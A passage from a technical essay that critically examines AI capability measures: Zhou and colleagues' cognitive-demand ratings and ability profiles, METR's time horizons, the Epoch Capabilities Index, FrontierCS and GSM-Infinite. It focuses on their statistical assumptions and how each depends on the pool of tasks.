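To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 instances per scale, with three people rating each instance. They discussed any instance on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and otherwise took the majority view. They measured agreement with the r_WG index, on which researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, and was lowest for knowledge of applied sciences, at 0.75. The human raters' agreement with each other before the discussions averaged 0.83.

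This index is lenient, however. It is defined as

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings) / (variance if raters chose levels at random).

Ratings chosen at random from six levels have a variance of 2.92. Two raters who always differ by exactly one level have a variance of 0.5, so they score 0.83. An average of 0.86 means that large disagreements are rare, but the raters could still be one level apart on most instances. Some ratings were much further apart. For a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilization, the researchers rated the demand for knowledge of applied sciences at level 0 and GPT-4o rated it at level 4.

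The ratings depend only moderately on the rater. DeepSeek-V3, another company's model comparable to GPT-4o, had an average agreement of 0.83 with the researchers, and a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters had 0.74. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the answer options of 200 questions, the agreement between GPT-4o's new and old ratings was 0.92.

### One curve for each demand

Plotting a model's success on all instances against their level on the scale for knowledge of natural sciences can underestimate that knowledge. The model may fail a question with easy science because the mathematics is hard. Using only instances that demand nothing except natural science would solve the problem, but such instances are very rare.

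As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues keep, for each level of a demand, only the instances on which no other demand has a higher level. For example, the curve for identifying relevant information leaves out a medical question that is at level 2 on that demand but level 5 on knowledge of applied sciences. No instance is at level 0 on every demand, so each curve has at most five points, for levels 1 to 5.

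The rule discards many instances. Only 3,786 of the 16,108 (24%) remain for natural sciences, none of them at level 1, and only about 300 are available for understanding minds. Discarding instances reduces precision only slightly on the larger scales. With 699 natural-science instances at level 5, the standard error of the success rate at that level is below 2 percentage points.

The larger problem is that the rule does not fully isolate the demand. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives the example of a question at level 4 for formal sciences and level 3 for natural sciences. A model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences will probably fail it because it knows too little natural science. The failure still lowers the model's curve for formal sciences but does not count toward its curve for natural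 sciences. The analysis also notes that the method treats a question at level 5 on one scale and at most 2 on the others the same as a question at level 5 on all scales, although the second is surely harder.

The measured ability therefore depends on which other demands accompany the one of interest, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. They also computed the profiles from a reduced set of 6,179 instances, after removing many with nearly identical demands, and found almost the same abilities. However, the reduced set still contains similar combinations of demands, so a collection with quite different ones could give other results.

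### Reading off the ability

Zhou and colleagues fit a logistic curve to the success rates and define ability as the area under it from level 0 upwards. They also describe ability as the level at which the model's success rate is 50%, because the two values are nearly equal when a curve starts close to 100%. For a weak model, they can differ considerably. For example, a fitted curve that starts at 38% with a slope parameter of 0.5 would reach 50% only at a level of −1, but the area under it is 0.95. At level 0.95, the model solves 27% of the instances. The area has the advantage that it cannot be negative, but for such models it cannot be read as the level with even odds of success.

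The study's main illustration uses Llama-3.1-405B, the largest of the Llama models. It solves 62% of the 3,786 natural-science instances and has an ability of 4.3. If an evaluator repeated the 699 level-5 instances 500 times, the model's average success rate would drop below 40%. Its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its characteristic curve.

In this thought experiment, the copies would make up 99% of the enlarged pool, so the average would nearly equal the success rate at level 5. If that success rate is 40%, repeating the instances only ten times would already lower the average to about 48%.

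The claim about the curve is true only if the fit does not give more weight to levels with more instances. If the fit counted every instance equally, level 5 would dominate, and the curve would have to match its success rate almost exactly. How far the estimated ability moved would then depend on how closely the model's results follow a logistic curve. Agent Y's results in the running example follow one closely, so 500 copies of the hardest level would lower its fitted 50% threshold only from 2.80 to 2.72.

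According to their methods section, Zhou and colleagues give the levels equal weight, except that levels with fewer than 100 instances count for less. The exception doesn't affect level 5 here, but copying instances could change the measured ability in other cases. If a level had 50 instances, duplicating them would give it full weight without adding any information.

Copies are also the most favourable case, because new level-5 questions would probably change the success rate at that level. Zhou and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they call ability "invariant to the task distribution", and *On the Measure of a Model* makes a similar overstatement.

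Average success on real benchmarks can depend strongly on the mix of demand levels. OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, has an easy and a hard part. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters solves 61.8% of the easy part and 13.3% of the hard part. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to higher reasoning demands, which are mostly at level 3 in the easy part and level 4 in the hard part. The ratings explain the direction of the change, but perhaps not all of its size. To drop this far within one level, the model's curve would have to be about four times as steep as Llama-3.1-405B's curve for natural sciences.

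### Do the levels form a ratio scale?

The levels are meant to reflect how rare success is among people. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) should be able to solve a question at level l, so success becomes ten times rarer with each level. Zhou and colleagues based this rule on how many people reach each stage of education, then extended it to the other scales. They regard the result as a ratio scale, on which a question at level 6 is twice as demanding as one at level 3.

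They explain "twice as demanding" as halving the log odds of success, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. This does not fit the curves they use. On a logistic curve with slope a and a 50% threshold of b, the log odds at level h are

a · (b − h).

Doubling the demand level h halves the log odds of success only if h is a third of the ability b. For an ability of 4.3, that level is about 1.4. Doubling the level from 3 to 6 changes the log odds from positive to negative.

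A better argument for a ratio scale is that the logarithm of rarity has a natural zero, the point at which everyone succeeds, and that changing the base only changes the unit. But this zero depends on the population. A physics question that half of all physicists but only one person in a thousand can solve is at 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale for physicists and at 3 on one for everybody. This zero also differs from the zero in the rubrics, which means that a question does not require the ability at all. A question that hardly anyone can solve may require no natural science.

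GPT-4o assigns levels by choosing among six descriptions, not by calculating them from success rates, so the levels directly provide only an order. Zhou and colleagues reply that researchers commonly treat scales with at least five ordered levels as interval or ratio scales, but this practice does not show that the steps between levels are equal. Whether they are equal matters whenever two models' curves cross.

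In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), including several researchers from the original study, tried to calibrate the levels to a human population, which they note nobody had done. They collected people's results on school tests such as PISA and TIMSS and on several cognitive tests, and asked a language model to estimate what share of the world's population would solve each question. From these estimates they calculated how much rarer success becomes with each level on each scale, instead of assuming a factor of ten throughout. Once the scales were comparable, current AI systems were further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

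The levels in a model's profile, such as a 5 in logic and a 4 in social sciences, can be compared only if a level means the same on both scales. A weakness of the new calibration is that it relies on a language model's guesses about people who never took the tests. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab considered this extrapolation too fragile and did not use it.

### Models above the top level

No instance in the collection has a level above 5, and the best of the 15 models still solve many instances at that level. Their estimated abilities therefore depend partly on the assumption that the success rate is zero at level 20. Zhou and colleagues add this artificial point to every fit and give it half of the total weight.

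For strong models this point can largely determine the result. Suppose a model's success rate falls evenly from 90% at level 1 to 80% at level 5. A logistic curve fitted by maximum likelihood has the following 50% thresholds:

| Artificial point | 50% threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 11.9 |
| Zero success at level 20 | 7.2 |
| Zero success at level 10 | 5.4 |

The test results are the same in all three rows. Level 20 is defensible because, by the rule of thumb, nobody on Earth could solve such a question, but the same is true of level 12. An ability of 7 should therefore be read as "above 5, by an uncertain amount".

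An ability score below 5 can still depend partly on extrapolation. If Llama-3.1-405B's curve falls from 50% at level 4.3 to 40% at level 5, the area under it is about 4.4, and a fifth of that area lies above level 5.

Strong models have since made this problem more common. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* covers 21 models and reports that the best scores now exceed 5 on every scale. It warns that the most capable models' scores depend mainly on how reliably they answer questions far below their limits. Such scores partly reflect careless mistakes or errors in the answer key. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric, for levels 5 to 10 and above, which raters would apply only to questions at the top of the first. Harder questions would then have to replace the artificial point as the main evidence about strong models.

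### Removing disputed items

The collection originally had 21,996 instances. GPT-4o rated each one for correctness of the answer key, objectivity and clarity, and Zhou and colleagues removed the 16% that received the lowest mark on any of the three. They removed another 0.9% because GPT-4o had not rated the instances' demands in a usable form. Two language models then graded GPT-4o's answers, and the researchers removed the roughly 12% of remaining instances on which the two did not clearly agree. In total, these steps removed 27% of the original instances.

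A human reviewer checked 50 of the instances GPT-4o had flagged under each quality criterion. The reviewer agreed with 70% of the flags for ambiguity and 68% of those for subjectivity. For flags of wrong answer keys, the reviewer agreed with 32%, disagreed with 6% and was uncertain about 62%. Many of the removed questions may therefore have been sound but too hard for the reviewer to judge.

These checks support the cleaning, but they don't measure its effect on the abilities. If Llama-3.1-405B did 20 percentage points worse on the removed instances than on the others at each level, restoring them would, by a rough calculation, lower its success rates by about 5 points and its ability by almost 0.4. If it did equally well on both, neither would change. An evaluator could measure the effect by computing the profiles with and without the removed instances.

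Another concern is that GPT-4o rated the demands, helped select the instances, graded answers and took the test itself. The ratings also predicted its results better than any other model's. Its role as rater does not seem to be the reason, because it remained the most predictable model when DeepSeek-V3 provided the ratings. The last round of cleaning could still have made GPT-4o more predictable, since it removed instances on which GPT-4o's answers were hard to grade.

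### Predicting success from the ratings

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which questions a model will solve. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, for each language model. The forest learned from the 19 ratings of some instances and the model's results on them, and then predicted the model's results on other instances. In the easiest test, these came from the same tasks as the training instances, while the harder tests used entire tasks or benchmarks that the researchers had held back from training.

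The ratings were compared with two methods that use the text of the question. One averages numerical representations of the question's words, and the other fine-tunes a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to predict success. A very simple method, added later, has GPT-4o rate only the question's difficulty on a scale from 1 to 5.

The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen solved instance has a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one. Using a model's average success rate as the prediction gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, because every instance gets the same prediction. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight given to the more accurate ones.

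| Basis of the prediction | New instances | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ratings by GPT-4o | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| 19 ratings by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.739 |
| 19 ratings by the 8-billion Llama model | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |
| One difficulty rating by GPT-4o | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Fine-tuned 8-billion Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Average of word representations | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

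The last two rows are from the preprint and the others from the *Nature* version, in which the figures for GPT-4o's ratings differ from the preprint's by no more than 0.001. (The *Nature* supplement appears to swap the captions for new tasks and new benchmarks in its results for the single difficulty rating.)

On new instances from familiar tasks, the ratings predict success about as well as the fine-tuned model, with a tiny fraction of the computation once the ratings exist. On unfamiliar material, they predict it better. They are also better calibrated. On new benchmarks, their predicted probabilities typically differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

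Part of the advantage comes from the rater, GPT-4o, which is much more capable than the fine-tuned Llama model. A fairer comparison uses ratings from a Llama model of the same size. On new instances and new tasks, these ratings do worse than fine-tuning, and on new benchmarks they do only slightly better (0.714 against 0.692).

It is also unclear whether all 19 ratings are necessary, since the single difficulty rating achieved about 80% of the full set's improvement over chance on new benchmarks. The single rating was marginally better for the two largest DeepSeek models (0.703 and 0.710, against 0.691 and 0.703 for the full set), but the full set was clearly better for GPT-4o (0.826 against 0.733). Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were generally harder to predict on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the ratings hardly beat the fine-tuned model (0.710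 against 0.704). This is a weakness in a method meant to predict how future systems will perform.

Some of the predictive power has little to do with abilities, since volume, atypicality and unguessability alone reach 0.742 on new instances and 0.644 on new benchmarks. The other ratings alone reach 0.827 and 0.731, so they contain most of the useful information.

### Predicting success from the abilities

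None of these tests uses the 18 ability scores. The random forest learns directly from the ratings and the model's results, so its success is evidence that the ratings are informative. It would predict just as well if the rule for selecting instances, the logistic fit and the point at level 20 were all badly chosen.

Zhou and colleagues tested the abilities separately with a formula that needs no training. For each demand, the formula calculates a probability of success from the model's ability and the question's level, using the one-parameter logistic model from item response theory. It then combines the 18 probabilities and the chance of guessing correctly into a single number, using a type of average that gives low values somewhat more influence than an ordinary mean does. The best version had an AUROC of 0.757, well below the random forest's 0.838 but above the single difficulty rating's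 0.729. However, the researchers tested the formula on the same collection they had used to estimate the abilities, so the test does not show how well a profile predicts results on new benchmarks.

The formula's probabilities are also poor, typically off by 11 percentage points, partly because demands that a model easily meets can outweigh one that it doesn't. Suppose a model has an ability of 2 in natural sciences and 4.3 in everything else, and faces an open question that demands level 5 in natural sciences and nothing else. The probability for natural sciences is 5%, but the 17 demands that the model easily meets raise the combined value to 70%, close to the 79% it would get if the question demanded nothing. The formula can still rank questions tolerably well, but it contradicts the idea that one missing ability is enough to explain a failure.

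A more informative test would replace a model's profile with that of another model with a similar average. If the predictions became clearly worse, the profile would contain information specific to that model. Otherwise, most of the predictive power would come from the questions' demands, and the differences between the 18 abilities would matter little.

### Later uses of the method

Other researchers have mainly used the ratings. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to choose small subsets of benchmarks that are cheaper to run, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) combines the rated collection with measures of models' propensities, or behavioural tendencies.

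The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used the ability scores to track progress over time and compare models with pupils aged 13 and 14. It took 183 TIMSS questions and constructed an imaginary pupil who solves every question that at least 20% of real pupils solve, and fails all the others. It estimates that language models overtook this pupil between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on every group of scales it could compare. Unlike the imaginary pupil, a real pupil near the top fifth of the class would miss some of the easier questions.

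*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares models' capability profiles with the demands of jobs, but cautions that a profile describes a model on its own. Companies increasingly give models memory, planning software and other tools, which can make up for a model's weaknesses. For example, a model doesn't need to keep track of objects out of view if a program does it. Evaluators have to test the whole system, because the model's profile may understate what the system can do.

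## Time horizons and capability indices as related measures

Several of the best-known measures of AI progress also place systems on a scale of difficulty, but they report a threshold or a fitted strength instead of an area. They depend less on the mix of easy and hard tasks than an average success rate does, but they still depend on the kinds of task in the pool. Some also depend on which other systems evaluators have tested.

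### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organization, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the model can work on its own (METR, 2026). A model with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person five hours, and when it succeeds, it is usually much faster than a person.

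Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR obtains the lengths. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of its 228 tasks it had no valid measurements and used an expert's value instead. METR then fits a logistic curve for each model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t,

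where p is the probability of success on a task that takes people t minutes. Each doubling of the length lowers the log odds of success by β. The 50% horizon is the length at which the right-hand side is zero, or 2^(α/β) minutes.

Suppose difficulty 0 in the running example stands for one minute and each further unit multiplies the time by four, so that the scale ends at about 17 hours. The logistic curves fitted earlier then give agent X a 50% horizon of 30 minutes and agent Y one of 48 minutes. The same curves give 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for X and 40 seconds for Y. Y has the longer horizon at 50% but a far shorter one at 80% because its curve is much flatter.

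The horizon is much less sensitive to the difficulty mix than the average success rate. Adding 300 tasks at the shortest level raises X's average from 49% to 66% and puts it ahead of Y. The fitted horizons only fall from 30 to 28 minutes for X and from 48 to 44 for Y, and their order stays the same. They fall because the fit now gives more weight to failures on short tasks.

METR also limits the influence of groups of similar tasks. It weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally. The result still depends on how METR groups tasks into families. If it split a family of 16 into two families of eight, their combined weight would rise from 4 to about 5.7.

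### What a new set of tasks changed

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the estimates from the two suites. The table shows five of the models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon in minutes, old suite | 50% horizon in minutes, new suite |
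|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The models were the same, but GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance, and a small part to new testing software. It thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days.

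METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and runs, so they cover the uncertainty from having a limited number of tasks of this kind. METR (2026) estimates that this uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction. The intervals do not cover the possibility that the suite contains the wrong kinds of task. They also somewhat understate the precision of comparisons between two models, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

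### Too few long tasks

The new suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR timed people on only five of them. No task is longer than 30 hours. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon lies near or beyond the end of the data, and the estimate depends heavily on the slope of the curve.

When a model solves most of the longest tasks, its estimated 50% horizon depends heavily on a few results. Suppose a model solves 90% of four-hour tasks and 80% of 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve through these two points gives a 50% horizon of 171 hours. If the model solves 75% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the horizon is 64 hours, and if it solves 85%, the horizon is about 2,900 hours. With 20 tasks at that length, one task solved or missed makes each of these differences. METR's fit is steadier because it uses results at all lengths, but it has the same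 weakness.

*How to game the METR plot* raised this problem for the older suite. Only 14 of its tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two more successes could lengthen the horizon considerably. Many of these were cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks, and a developer could raise its model's score by training on similar ones.

The intervals have widened as models have improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By June 2026, METR could no longer find an upper limit for the strongest models. After running Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, METR (2026) concluded that it would need more hard tasks to bound the model's capabilities by testing alone.

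METR has since extended the suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November evaluation of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Adding longer tasks leaves weaker models' horizons roughly unchanged if success keeps falling with human completion time in the same way, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it will.

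### Tasks of equal length are not equally hard

Human time predicts the success of AI systems well across METR's suite as a whole, but much less well in part of it. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task from the results of 26 AI systems and then asked how this difficulty rises with human time. They allowed any curve that never falls, whereas METR's formula assumes a straight line on the logarithmic scale. Their model for the difficulty of a task is

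difficulty = f(log₂ t) + effect of the task family + effect of the single task.

The function f was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Increasing a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart. On task families left out of the fit, the new curves predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 measures. The improvement was largest for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these systems' horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

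Repeated runs are further evidence that length leaves out much of what makes a task hard. If a system had the same chance of success on all tasks of a given length, and its runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A system with a 50% horizon of one hour nearly always solves some one-hour tasks and nearly always fails others, so the horizon is a poor guide to whether it will solve any particular one.

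Nguyen and Fithian also found that their fitted abilities, which are not in units of time, almost match METR's horizons after rescaling. These abilities match METR's horizons better than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons do. The straight line on METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of general ability at software tasks even where its conversion into minutes is wrong.

Equally long tasks may differ in difficulty partly because some are messier. METR has scored its tasks on features such as limited resources and an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, though their success on clean and messy tasks improved at similar speeds. Nobody has found a simple feature that explains most of the remaining differences. When a language model graded METR's tasks on about 25 features, including how easily an agent can check its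 own score, nearly all of them had weak or uncertain links with success. The tasks may be too similar to reveal stronger links, since the suite contains only software tasks that a program can score.

The differences are larger outside such tasks. METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a similar finding for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In the November evaluation, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon measured on software tasks should therefore not be applied to work that depends on judgement.

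The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, because averaging only the successful ones underestimates task length. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these variations, because multiplying all task lengths by the same factor does not affect the growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks.

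### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. It doesn't need human times, because it estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the scores of AI models. The model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter formula from item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of a single item. The slope is low if the benchmark contains items of widely differing difficulty, since scores then rise slowly as models improve.

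The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model needed results on at least four benchmarks, so that the benchmarks overlapped enough to be comparable. The formula does not determine the scale's zero or unit, so the researchers set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the first GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65.

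Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale. The November 2026 issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reports a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 a week later. Since the index has no natural zero, a score of 174 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 87. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

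Unlike the average success rate, the index does not disadvantage a model that has only taken hard benchmarks, because the fit accounts for their difficulty. But the index is computed from each benchmark's average score, so it keeps the weaknesses of averages within a benchmark. If the evaluator adds easy items and all models' scores rise accordingly, the fit can compensate by lowering the benchmark's difficulty. It cannot compensate fully if the change favours some models, as when 300 easy instances raise X's average by 17 percentage points and Y's by only six.

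Faulty items have a similar effect. If a tenth of a benchmark's items are impossible for any model to pass, scores cannot exceed 90%. With a slope of 1, a score of 90% corresponds to a capability 2.2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, so even a much more capable model would appear to be only 2.2 units above it. The researchers mention such ceilings as a limitation.

As the researchers acknowledge, a benchmark gains weight when its designers split it in two, and this can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose the index used only two benchmarks with the same slope, the pool with 300 extra easy instances and the pool with 300 extra hard ones. X leads by 7 points on the first and Y by 14 on the second, so Y has the higher index. If the designers of the first benchmark published it as three separate tests with the same slope, X would have the higher index. The researchers would prefer to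 fit individual questions, but only averages are published for many benchmarks.

A model's index can also change when Epoch AI adds other models, since their scores affect the estimated benchmark difficulties. The researchers think the estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because hardly any model has done well on them yet. Scores near zero give little information about how far a benchmark's difficulty exceeds the models' capability.

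A single number describes models reasonably well but doesn't show their specialities. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the fit underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On GeoBench, which requires images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Adding more programming benchmarks would therefore favour Claude models.

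The researchers also converted the index into time horizons. In their data, capability explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, and the fitted conversion is

horizon = e^(3.69 · C − 4.58) minutes.

For GPT-5, this conversion gives a time horizon of about three hours, between METR's two estimates of 2.3 and 3.6 hours. Applying it to newer models assumes that the relationship holds beyond the range in which researchers have checked it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, which probably explains part of the gap. The rest could come from the extrapolation or from differences in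 how the companies measured time and success.

### The FrontierCS index

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that adapts Epoch AI's method to single tasks. The researchers took the published code of computer science papers, deleted each paper's main contribution and asked AI agents to write something better. The 48 tasks cover 13 fields, such as databases, cryptography and robotics. An agent passes a task only if its code beats the original on every metric, for example both speed and accuracy, in every test case. The best of 12 agents, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 58% of its runs. There were 16 tasks that no agent passed.

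The index estimates the strength of the agents and the difficulty of the tasks together. The probability that a run beats the original on a given metric is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + u − β))),

where θ is the agent's strength, β the difficulty of the metric and u a random effect for the run, which is the same for all metrics of the task. Ten points on the index correspond to one unit of θ, and the model Kimi K2.7 marks zero. A task's difficulty is the index value at which an agent would pass it half the time.

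The shared run effect u matters because a pass requires success on every metric. Suppose a task has three metrics, and an agent's strength equals the difficulty of each. If the three results were independent, the agent would pass 12.5% of the time. With the run effect that Mang and colleagues estimated, it would pass about 27% of the time, because a run that goes well tends to succeed on all three metrics.

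The fit also uses how far each run's overall score lies above or below that of the original code. This helps with the 16 tasks that nobody passed, which have no finite best-fitting difficulty in a model that uses only passes and fails. A near miss on one of these tasks suggests a lower difficulty than a complete failure does. An assumption about how widely difficulties vary keeps the estimate finite, so the estimate depends partly on that assumption. Mang and colleagues do not rank individual tasks by difficulty, because the estimates are too uncertain.

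If every run of a task either beats both of two metrics or misses both, the fit treats them as one metric. Adding an exact copy of a metric therefore doesn't change the fit, whereas splitting a benchmark does change the Epoch Capabilities Index. The fit doesn't merge duplicate tasks, so a second copy of a task would still count. Three of the 48 tasks come from the same paper on fast data analysis, so an agent that is good at this kind of work benefits three times.

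The median task is about as difficult as the strongest agent can handle. The benchmark can therefore still distinguish between stronger agents, whereas METR's older suite had few tasks left that the best models failed. The benchmark is less informative about weak agents. With so few tasks (48), the 90% intervals separate only agents that are far apart on the scale.

The ranking also changes with how much money an agent may spend. Mang and colleagues kept the task difficulties fixed and counted every run that exceeded a given budget as a failure. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at the smallest budgets and Claude Opus 5.5 at the largest. Any measure of agents that can keep working on a problem, including the area under the curve, needs a stated budget.

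### Generated problems and a reported area

A computer program can generate as many problems as needed at any level of complexity, so an evaluator can use the same number at each level and add harder levels until the agent fails. *GSM-Infinite* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for school arithmetic and reports the area under the curve.

The generator builds a network of quantities, some of which depend on others, and turns it into a text problem. Difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed to reach the answer. This scale has a natural zero and a meaningful unit, and it does not depend on the results of people or other models. The generator can also add irrelevant quantities to make the text longer, so an area under the curve applies only to a given amount of irrelevant text.

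The benchmark score is the area under the curve of accuracy against number of operations, from two operations to the point where accuracy drops below 5%. On the hardest of the benchmark's three problem sets, DeepSeek-R1 scored 8,574 and OpenAI's o3-mini 5,770. Accuracy is in percent, so dividing by 100 gives capabilities of about 86 and 58 operations. Accuracy first fell below 50% at 100 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and at 70 for o3-mini. Both models date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

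The cut-off keeps the area finite even if a model occasionally guesses right on extremely long problems. It removes little from a curve that falls steeply, such as X's. A model that stayed at 4% for another 200 operations would lose eight operations of area. DeepSeek-R1 had not fallen below 10% at 130 operations, so its area may instead be too small because the scale ended too early.

The area still depends on the pool, even though the supply of problems is unlimited. The generator's rules determine which networks and wordings occur at each number of operations, and a different generator could produce easier or harder problems with the same number of operations. The area measures how many steps of this kind of arithmetic a model can carry out, which is much narrower than what the other measures are meant to capture.

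### The measures compared

The table includes the area under the curve for comparison.

| Measure | Difficulty scale | Summary | Dependence on other agents | Remaining dependence on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (area) | Chosen by the evaluator | Area under the curve | None if difficulties are fixed in advance | Kinds of task at each level; end of the scale |
| METR's time horizon | Logarithm of human working time | 50% threshold | None if each model has its own curve | Kinds of task at each length; number of long tasks |
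| Epoch Capabilities Index | Benchmark difficulty, fitted to scores | Fitted strength | Yes | Choice and splitting of benchmarks; items in each |
| FrontierCS index | Task difficulty, fitted to results | Fitted strength | Yes | Choice of the 48 tasks |
| GSM-Infinite | Number of operations | Area until accuracy falls below 5% | None | The generator's rules; amount of irrelevant text |
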